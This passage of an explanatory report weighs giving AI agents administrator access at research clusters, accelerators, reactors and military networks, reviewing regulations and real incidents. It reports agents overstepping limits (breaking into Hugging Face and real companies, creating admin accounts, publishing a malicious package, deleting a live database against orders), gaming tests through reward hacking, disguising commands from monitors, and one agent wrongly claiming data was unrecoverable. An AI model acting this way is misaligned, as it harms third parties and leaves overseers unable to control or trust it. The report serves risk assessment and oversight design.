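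Hugging Face lost control of some internal data and credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, and reported the matter to the police. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents had also worked from a container that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left the container open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's platform was never compromised.

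During the clean-up, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found key material left behind by the earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access, so closing the original agents' account would not have ended the danger.

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents acted as they did and on whether they tampered with records. OpenAI's explanation is reward hacking, in which the agents looked online for solutions to their test. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that set. METR also describes cheating, but concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts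 it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it.

OpenAI's response to early warnings is also disputed. An alert on 27 June led its staff to the agents' activity in the package store, and they advised that the test could continue. Representative Casar's office criticized OpenAI for allowing evaluations to continue after this alert and another on 5 July, and for not stating how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

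A repair agent on a university cluster would have a much more ordinary assignment than the agents in the OpenAI incident, and it would usually have the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, its production instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier level. But the agents in the incident started with permission to install software from a shared store and became the store's administrators, and the same route would exist on most clusters. On the invented cluster, such a store would supply programs to all 2,000 machines.

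### Government websites and an ordinary research question

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and had used Census Bureau data (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The agents had internet access during training and evaluation. OpenAI found the activity while reviewing its models' behaviour, and saw no sign that they had used SEC credentials, reached private information or changed anything.

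In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report more aggressive behaviour, which they found in public web archives. They describe agents that made more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website on 17 June, including a rudimentary hacking attempt that failed. The requests match a question in a public test of web research, which asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to reported victims of racial harassment. If the match is right, the agents tried to hack the site while looking up a statistic, though nobody had asked them to hack anything.

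There are no known losses. The Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases, and Cable and colleagues found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. The main dispute is over whose agents they were. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI, and the company said it was reviewing the findings. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute similar failed attempts against Canada's national archive to OpenAI.

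This incident did far less harm than the intrusion into Hugging Face, but it may be closer to what would happen at a scientific facility. Even an agent with read-only access can put a heavy load on a database when it doesn't get an answer.

### Anthropic's three unauthorized accesses

OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The models were told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were also told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

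In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows from a live database. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to gain further access. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

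The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been misinformed about where they were. That explains much of what happened, but the company's own account also includes evidence against this view. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded from weak evidence, including the date on the computers, that the internet was simulated. In August, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that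 Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so a mistaken connection cannot explain that case.

System administrators often have false information about their systems. If the inventory of the invented cluster wrongly listed a machine as empty, the agent could follow its instructions exactly and still erase somebody's work.

### A deleted database and a faulty backup program

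In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent could change both the program and its live database. Lemkin wrote in public posts at the time that he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He found out in the same working session, when he questioned the agent.

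The agent told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, but he restored the records himself, so the lasting loss was small. Operations staff who believe such a claim may give up on data they could have saved. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. It is unclear why the agent issued the command. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

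Conventional software can do far worse. In December 2021, Kyoto University's supercomputer lost about 34 million files with no AI involved. The university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) puts the loss at roughly 77 terabytes, belonging to 14 research groups. The university could not restore the files of four of those groups from backup.

The cause was a backup program from the supercomputer's supplier, Hewlett Packard's Japanese company. The program was supposed to delete old, unneeded logs. After a careless modification, it deleted files from the researchers' main storage instead, according to the explanation reproduced in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data*. It was able to do this because backup software needs access to everyone's files.

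The deletions at Kyoto University went on for 43 hours, at an average of about 220 files a second. They affected only files that nobody had updated since 3 December, and researchers may be slow to miss files they are not working on. In its notice, the university attributed the deletions to the backup program but did not explain how anyone discovered the problem. The supplier accepted full responsibility, The Stack reported. The university later replaced the faulty part of the program with a method that deletes nothing. It also changed its backups to keep deleted files for about a week.

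The Kyoto failure is a suitable baseline for the director's decision because the alternative to an agent is a mix of scripts and tired people, and both fail. The supplier's staff could have read this script before it ran, but nobody caught the error. An agent might have noticed that it was deleting research data and stopped, or it might equally have written the faulty command itself on a night when nobody was checking.

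### Gaps in the record

These incidents do not establish a failure rate for a repair agent. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs in Anthropic's tests, but each run contains many actions, so the total is not comparable to the 146,000 actions a year that the invented agent would take. The models also had orders to break into something, and they could do harm outside the test only where someone had left a connection open. A repair agent's failure rate could be far higher or far lower than six in 141,006.

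Successes are missing from the record as well. Agents may have completed millions of privileged actions without trouble, but hardly anyone publishes those counts. Near misses usually go unreported too, although they would be more informative than the rare disasters. If a storage server rejects an agent's command to erase it, the only trace may be a line in a log.

Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events.

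Some incidents probably go unnoticed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has pointed out that when a model breaks out of a test to report that it has finished a task, the report reveals the breakout. A model that broke out for another reason might leave no such sign. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent agents that made little effort to hide.

The settings of these cases differ from a laboratory's in important ways. The worst AI incidents happened in security tests with safeguards switched off, and Kyoto is the only scientific facility among the cases. No case is known to have begun with prompt injection or stolen agent credentials, which are two of the four causes on the hazard list. No agent was controlling an accelerator, a reactor or a robot, and the cases offer no direct evidence of how often an interlock would stop an agent's mistake.

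## Who may approve access at civilian facilities

The official advice closest to the director's question is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partners from the other Five Eyes countries. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May. The advice is not binding, but a civilian facility also has to follow rules that are, most of which date from before language models could operate systems. Some of these rules do not let the director make the decision.

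### Low-risk tasks and growing autonomy

The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes. The right-hand column applies each class to the invented cluster.

| Class of risk | What it covers | On the invented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or somebody impersonates it | A thief with the agent's login can reach every machine |
| Design and configuration | Poor choices at set-up, such as checking permissions only once | The agent keeps its administrator rights after a repair ends |
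| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody intended, or an attacker steers it | The agent turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents, tools and outside components | A corrupted tool reports false faults, and the agent reinstalls healthy machines |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted or who answers for it | The logs show that the agent wiped a machine, but not why |

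The agencies illustrate this class of behaviour with a hypothetical case much like the director's. A company lets an agent install software updates and gives it write access across the file system. Someone outside the IT group asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

The agencies' main advice is never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet they also recommend phased deployment, in which an organization gives an agent more access and independence as evaluations support it, and takes them back after failures. And they call for precautions that an agent confined to low-risk tasks would hardly need: temporary credentials for "high-impact or privileged actions", and human approval for actions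 where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records.

One way to reconcile the two is to treat the limit as permanent, so that an agent gains independence only within low-risk work. This reading is supported by the agencies' position that agents approved for low-risk tasks should be unable to move into riskier ones autonomously, although people could still approve them for those tasks. The limit could also be a starting point, because the agencies tell organizations to begin with low-risk tasks and to put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. This second reading fits the text better, but the agencies give no test for when these are mature enough, so a director who relies on it is making a personal judgement.

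The conflict shrinks if a facility judges a task together with the access the agent uses for it. Reinstalling a machine is risky for an agent with root access to the whole cluster, but much less so for one that must use the small program described earlier. The agencies suggest something similar when they advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. On that basis, most of the invented agent's 400 daily actions could count as low-risk, but not the seven that affect every user. The agencies set no end date for their advice against broad access, and the single all-purpose account that the operations team requested goes against that advice on either reading.

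Requiring human approval for system resets would also add a lot of work for the operations team. With 35 faults a day, the agent would restart or reinstall machines about 12,800 times a year, often at night, when it would have to wake an administrator for approval. Because the agencies ask for approval only where an error would have serious consequences, the director could exempt machines that hold no users' work, and should record the reason.

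In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to limit AI agents to low-risk uses, this time addressing individuals. An AI assistant had booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal.

The document is not legally binding, and the six agencies disclaim liability and tell readers not to treat it as legal advice. A facility can ignore it, though a court, an insurer or a funder might later ask why it did.

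### Advice for physical equipment

Nine agencies, including the FBI and the German and Dutch cyber-security authorities, back CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means control systems and other programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world, such as fire and door controls. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, because they are not reliable enough and can produce plausible falsehoods.

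They also advise facilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice. They prefer that facilities send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, so that the AI has no standing connection to it. Any process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

The experiment at the Advanced Light Source fits only part of this advice. It kept a human in the loop, but the agent had a live connection to the control system, whereas the agencies describe language models as typically working on business networks with exported data. The agencies do not forbid this arrangement, and their principles are voluntary. Still, a laboratory that dropped the approval step would be going against the advice of nine agencies based on one reported measurement.

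The agencies would also have owners consider whether an established technology meets the need before turning to AI. On the invented cluster, that means trying fixed restart scripts first. Judging by Lablup's records, scripts would probably leave many failures unrepaired, so the operations team could probably still make a case for an agent.

### Security controls and the agent's identity

US federal agencies must choose security controls for their computer systems from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls include least privilege and the protection of logs, and they apply to an AI agent's account as to any other. Before a system may operate, a senior official called the authorizing official must formally accept the remaining risk, and a significant change can require a new authorization. Giving an agent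 root access to a federal supercomputer would plausibly be such a change. If so, the authorizing official would have to sign, even if the centre's director had already agreed.

NIST has not yet adapted the catalogue to agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan for overlays that tailor the catalogue to particular kinds of system. One would cover single agents and another would cover groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the only draft available was an annotated outline for predictive AI, dating from January.

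Its work on identity is also at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post drawing on the public comments, argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. An agent that uses somebody else's account can impersonate that person, making it hard for the facility to establish who did what. The post also warns against long-lived keys, which anyone who obtains them can use.

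For the invented cluster, this means the agent should have its own account, with a named owner and credentials that expire when a repair ends, rather than share an administrator's login. The university would be free to do otherwise, because federal security rules do not usually apply to a university's own cluster. A grant or contract can make them apply, as contracts involving controlled government information often do.

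### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply yet. The uses it classes as high-risk include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists critical infrastructure among the standalone uses, which the rules were originally due to cover from August 2026.

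The Act defines critical infrastructure more narrowly than the phrase suggests. An agent that served as a safety component at a nuclear power station would probably be covered because the station supplies electricity, but a particle accelerator supplies none of the services the Act lists. A research cluster might qualify as digital infrastructure if it sold cloud or data-centre services, but an agent that repairs its computers would be a safety component only if it also protected people or the building, for example by controlling the fire alarms. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, though that would hardly cover a commercial agent bought to run a computer centre. It also exempts military uses, for which armed forces have their own directives.

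If the invented cluster were in Europe, the high-risk duties would probably not apply to its agent even after 2027, although the agent could erase the work of thousands of researchers. A power station that used an agent as a safety component would have to monitor how the agent performed, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee it.

### Changes outside the approved safety analysis

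Facilities with serious physical hazards have long had to control changes to their equipment and procedures. In the United States, the Department of Energy's 2022 accelerator safety order, 420.2D, binds laboratories through their contracts. An accelerator must have a written safety analysis and a safety envelope, which is a set of operating limits that the Department approves. An AI agent's own operating limits should be well within that envelope.

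If staff propose an activity that the analysis may not cover, or discover an unexpected condition, they have to review it as a possible "unreviewed safety issue". If the review finds a significant hazard outside the approved analysis, the activity has to wait for the Department's approval.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates commercial and research reactors. Under its rule on changes, tests and experiments, a reactor's owner may alter the plant without the commission's prior approval only if the change meets eight criteria. For example, the change must not make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely, or create the possibility of a type of accident that nobody has analysed. A change that fails any of the criteria needs a licence amendment. The Department of Energy applies a similar review at its own nuclear facilities. In May 2025, President Trump ordered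 the commission to revise its regulations within 18 months, so the rule's wording may have changed.

These rules were not written with language models in mind. Whether handing an operator's role to an agent counts as a change depends largely on what the safety analysis assumed about the operator.

Accelerator safety analyses often assume that operators will make mistakes, and rely on interlocks to keep people safe. If an agent can send only the commands that an operator could send, within the same limits, the analysis may already cover the agent's worst mistake. Staff would have to carry out and record the review, but might not need the Department's approval. This reasoning does not apply if the operator is part of the protection. For instance, a safety envelope may require a minimum number of trained staff on duty, and at many machines people search an enclosed area before the beam comes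 on. A laboratory that gave either role to an agent would alter a protection that the analysis relies on.

The reactor tests are much harder to pass. The owner would have to show that the agent would not increase the chance of a safety equipment malfunction by more than a minimal amount, and nobody can yet reliably estimate how often such agents fail. US rules also allow only people with an operator's licence, who have to pass medical checks and examinations, to use the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. The owner could argue that the agent is equipment, like the automatic controls reactors already have, but adding it would very probably still need the commission's approval, because equipment that adjusts a reactor's power is part of the plant's licensed design.

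In British nuclear site licences, Condition 22 covers modifications to the plant, and Condition 36 covers changes to a site's organization or resources that may affect safety. A site that replaced control-room staff with an agent would probably have to satisfy both, because it would be changing both its equipment and its staffing.

The table gives the likely approver in five US cases. These are readings of the rules, and a regulator could decide otherwise.

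| Proposed access for the agent | Who would probably have to approve it |
|---|---|
| Administrator account on a university cluster that holds no restricted data | The director, under the university's own rules |
| Administrator account on a federal supercomputer | The authorizing official |
| Changing accelerator settings, within the existing safety analysis | Laboratory management, after a recorded safety review |
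| Taking over a duty that an accelerator's safety envelope assigns to staff | The Department of Energy |
| Adjusting the power of a commercial reactor | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

### Rules at individual supercomputer centres

Local policy matters most where no outside body has to approve access. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans autonomous AI workflows on the university's supercomputers. It counts a workflow as autonomous if an agent may act repeatedly, without a person approving each action, until it reaches a goal. Safeguards written only into the agent's instructions do not count as human oversight. Researchers may still train models, run chatbots and use coding assistants, as long as a person controls what runs. Staff may stop activity that looks like an unsupervised agent before establishing what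 the user intended.

The hypothetical repair agent would clearly meet Arizona's definition of an autonomous workflow. But the policy is aimed at users and software running through their accounts, and it does not specify who could approve an agent for the staff who run the machines. A director who copied the policy would still need a separate rule for those staff.

Agents are heavily used on Harvard's research cluster, where they revised and resubmitted jobs much faster than people did. Arizona probably gives up that speed, since its examples of prohibited work include resubmitting jobs based on earlier results. But some of Harvard's agents also weakened security protections, the kind of behaviour Arizona's policy is meant to prevent.

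Agents in the *PegasusAI Studio* deployment must ask before submitting a workflow. This keeps a person in charge of what the machine runs without requiring approval for every edit.

A ban is also hard to enforce if agents share their users' accounts, as they did at Harvard, because staff cannot easily tell agents from people. Giving agents separate identities, as NIST recommends, would make Arizona's rule much easier to apply.

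### Who answers for harm

An agent cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so responsibility has to fall on people and organizations. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own misleading answer, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer. The ruling concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts, but a facility would still be unwise to expect that it could blame its agent.

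Arizona treats whatever an agent does through a researcher's account as the researcher's own act. This rule gives researchers a strong reason to supervise their agents, but it seems harsh when planted text has hijacked the agent, as in Li's example. The rule also makes little sense for an administrators' agent, because the people whose files the agent might delete did not choose it and cannot supervise it.

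Responsibility for an agent used by administrators belongs first with the facility that approved it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organizations state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. For physical equipment, CISA and its partners likewise hold that humans are ultimately responsible for safety.

Under international conventions, the operator of a nuclear site is usually liable for nuclear damage, regardless of whose equipment failed. The United States reaches a similar result through insurance and government indemnities. A company that supplied a faulty AI agent might therefore pay nothing towards the damage from a radioactive release, unless its contract with the operator required it to. This gives the operator most of the incentive to be careful.

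Software vendors commonly limit their liability by contract, so a facility has to negotiate protection before it signs. CISA and its partners advise owners to demand details of any AI features and to have vendors report any signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. The director of a university computing cluster, for example, could also ask for notice before the vendor replaces the model, since a new model may behave differently from the one that staff tested. If another company developed the model, the university may have a contract only with the vendor, and that contract should require the vendor to pass on the developer's warnings.

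A facility can also take on an AI provider's legal duties without meaning to. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that, under the Act, an organization repurposing someone else's AI system for a high-risk use assumes a provider's obligations. This could happen to a power station that turned a general-purpose agent into a safety component.

A revised European directive on product liability covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective agent could claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive does little for research institutions, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes.

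Compensation may not repair the damage. Kyoto University's supplier accepted full responsibility, but some of the deleted files were lost for good. If the agent on the hypothetical cluster wiped the shared storage server, the university would have to answer to every group that lost work. It could recover from the vendor only what the contract allowed, which might be no more than the fees it had paid.

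## What differs in military and classified systems

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, has run commercial reasoning models on a classified network since 2025. Its Venado supercomputer spent its first year on research in fields such as materials science and the treatment of disease before moving to the classified network. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear warheads, reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o-series models by August 2025 (NNSA, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3.

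Researchers at the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting head, also described using AI to analyse diagnostic data, design experiments and improve "facility operations". Of these uses, only the last might involve administrators' work, and it could mean no more than planning maintenance.

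Neither announcement describes what the model can read or change, whether it has tools, or who supervises it. The published facts are consistent with the least risky arrangement, in which the model only answers questions, but they do not rule out a riskier one. It is also unclear which model Venado runs today. Los Alamos will get two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, built to run both agents and conventional simulations. NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 but has not announced whether an agent will administer either machine.

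### Agents in the armed forces

The Pentagon gives its staff commercial models through GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 and now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. ChatGPT is approved for unclassified work, following months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). About 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel have used the platform, and roughly half a million use it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). These counts are rough, since *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official a day later.

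Staff have also used GenAI.mil to build about 100,000 agents. Most probably do office work, since the platform began as a tool for back-office tasks, but public accounts do not describe what the agents are allowed to change. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, plans to extend the most capable models to the secret and top-secret networks, and to special access programmes, which are closed even to most people with top-secret clearance.

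Other programmes could give AI influence over military computers without giving it an administrator's account. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a plan to use AI to classify military information. If such a system could lower a document's classification, it could expose the document to thousands more readers. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reports that the new procedures took effect on 8 September. Software that an agent writes may later run with privileges the agent never had.

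The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 named two further agent projects, one for battle management and planning and one for office workflows. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command concerns drones rather than computer administration. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 2027. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, a US system that combines intelligence data and helps staff select targets.

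No public report on these programmes describes an agent with an administrator's account on a military network. Armed forces may have given an agent such an account in secret, so a commander cannot infer from the lack of reports that others have judged doing so too dangerous.

### Adversaries, isolation, delay and escalation

An agent on a military network is a target for foreign intelligence services, whereas a university's repair agent is most likely to meet planted text from thieves or vandals. Foreign intelligence services can spend years on one attack and do not need it to make money. They may also write some of what the agent reads, since the military's own intelligence staff work with intercepted messages, captured files and foreign news reports. Because the Pentagon buys commercial models, an adversary can rent a public version of the same model and test attacks on it until one works.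 That attack might then work on every network that uses the model.

A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, which makes it harder for outsiders to reach an agent and for the agent to send anything out. Malicious software still spread through classified US military networks in 2008, and a deputy defense secretary later called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Text planted to manipulate an agent can also arrive in a file that staff have good reason to bring in.

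Isolating a network also keeps out the AI model's developer. A company that hosts its own model can search its records for misuse, warn its customers and withdraw a faulty version within hours. Anthropic found its models' intrusions by searching its own test records, but it could not search a classified network's records without cleared staff and the government's permission. Updates are also slower. OpenAI had released GPT-5, the successor to o3, three weeks before Los Alamos announced that Venado was running o3. The commander of an isolated network therefore needs people on site who can monitor the agent and replace it without the developer's help.

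Giving the agent direct access to shared systems would save about three hours of downtime a year on the invented university cluster. Those three hours could matter far more on a network that carries air-defence data, because an attacker can choose when the outage happens. A yearly average would therefore understate the harm from waiting for a person. However, important military networks usually have staff on duty all night, so the wait might be five minutes instead of 45. An adversary who knew that the agent gained extra powers in an emergency would also have a reason to create one.

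**Escalation.** Faults in supporting computers have produced false warnings of nuclear attack. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live US missile-warning system and appeared to show a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a failed computer chip caused another false alarm. Officers checked the warnings against radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. If one agent administered both the warning computers and the systems used to check them, a single mistake could remove that protection.

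Another danger is that an agent could leave its assigned network. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the two companies took days to work out what had happened. If agents on a US military network similarly broke into a Russian or Chinese system, that country's government might reasonably treat the break-in as a deliberate attack, and it would have little reason to believe an American explanation about a faulty test.

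### Whether the rules on weapons cover an administrator's agent

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The armed forces must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

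Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including defences that intercept sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. The Pentagon has already accepted less review where delay could be fatal, but only for a narrow task under human supervision.

The 2023 directive does not cover an agent that only administers computers, because it excludes both systems that are not weapons and autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

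The directive could still matter if the agent maintained an autonomous weapon's software. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms would require a new senior review, and smaller changes might require new tests. An agent with root access could make such a change during a routine repair, before anyone had considered whether a review was necessary. The directive may also come to cover more software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software that leads to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, administering that software would be much harder to treat as ordinary computer work.

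President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so a commander would have to check which text is in force.

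Other documents that NSPM-11 ordered are more likely to apply to an administrator's agent. They include a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, due within 90 days, and baseline security practices and standard testing methods, due within 120 days. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex. Any of these could settle whether an agent may hold root access on a military network, and that decision may be classified.

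Congress requires the defense secretary to notify its defense committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The directive does not apply to an AI agent with administrative control of a system, so the Pentagon could approve one without a waiver, and this law would not require it to tell Congress.

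British policy is less focused on weapons. Joint Service Publication 936 governs the Ministry of Defence's use of AI in general. According to a comparison of allied standards on The Cove, an Australian Army website, it calls for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility. A British repair agent would probably fall under JSP 936, but the word "appropriate" leaves the commander to decide how much oversight the agent needs.

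### Human control of nuclear decisions

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress enacted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the requirement that humans act deliberately to carry it out.

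NSPM-11 leaves the current position somewhat unclear. It cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued with it, which had repeated the commitment to a human in the loop. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. But it did not repeal the statement Congress enacted, and the classified annex may contain its own rule.

These commitments cover decisions and safeguards, not permissions for computer accounts. They would not stop an agent from repairing a base's payroll servers. But an agent with root access to computers that carry missile warnings or check launch orders could alter the information a person relied on, or block a genuine order, even if a person still made every decision. The references to "informing" the decision and confirming orders arguably cover that agent. A commander should not treat human control of the final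 decision as permission to automate everything that supports it.

### How people earn access, and what carries over

The armed forces already give individuals access they could use to do enormous damage, and rely on three practices to make this tolerable. The first is the security clearance, for which investigators examine an applicant's criminal record, debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and interview people who know the applicant. Someone with a clearance still needs a reason to see any particular file.

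People who work with nuclear weapons face further checks. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program requires annual medical and psychological assessments, random drug and alcohol tests, and regular reviews by a supervisor. A supervisor with a serious concern can immediately take someone off sensitive duties, before anyone has established whether it is justified.

The two-person rule applies to the most dangerous work. At least two authorized people must be present, neither can complete the task alone, and each must be able to recognize a wrong or unauthorized action by the other.

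| Practice | What carries over to an agent | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Tracing who trained the model and who has handled its files; limiting what it may read to what the task needs | Interviews with acquaintances, and the threat of prison |
| Reliability programme | Regular testing, constant observation, and suspension on suspicion | Checks for illness, drinking and personal troubles |
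| Two-person rule | Dividing authority over a dangerous command | Using a second copy of the same model as the second person |

In some respects a model is easier to vet than a person. A clearance investigator has to judge a human administrator on a single life history, much of which no one observed. Staff can give a model the same fault thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, and can include wartime emergencies that no recruit could safely rehearse. They can also test one copy while another works, and restore an earlier version if the new one performs poorly.

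Those results are not equivalent to clearing thousands of employees, however, because they all concern one model. Any weakness that the tests missed is present in every copy. Wrongly clearing a disloyal administrator exposes the systems that person can reach, whereas a weakness in a model that administers 50 networks exposes all 50 on the same day. A thief who steals the model's files can also test attacks on a private copy, which nobody can do with a human administrator. The test results could also be misleading if the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved differently.

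Updates create another difficulty because a new version of a model may respond differently to a fault that the old one handled well, whereas a person changes slowly enough for last year's assessment to remain useful. A commander could have each version assessed from scratch. Rerunning tests would be much cheaper than reinvestigating a person, but it would still take time, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly.

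The two-person rule depends on the two people making different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two checkers has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a harmful command from an agent. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss one such command in 10,000. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses 90% of the commands that the first one misses, both will miss about one in 111, which is little better than using one checker.

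Copies of the same model may also cooperate, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. A model from another developer would be a better second checker, but it might have learned from similar data, and the same planted text could mislead both. A person is more clearly independent if they have a separate source of information about the system and enough time to use it.

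Deterrence hardly carries over from human administrators to AI agents. A human administrator who sabotages a network risks prison, and colleagues know it. Staff can switch off or delete an agent, but there is no good reason to expect that threat to restrain it as the threat of prison restrains a person. The people who approve the agent can still be punished, and NSPM-11 keeps commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI.

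### The argument over speed

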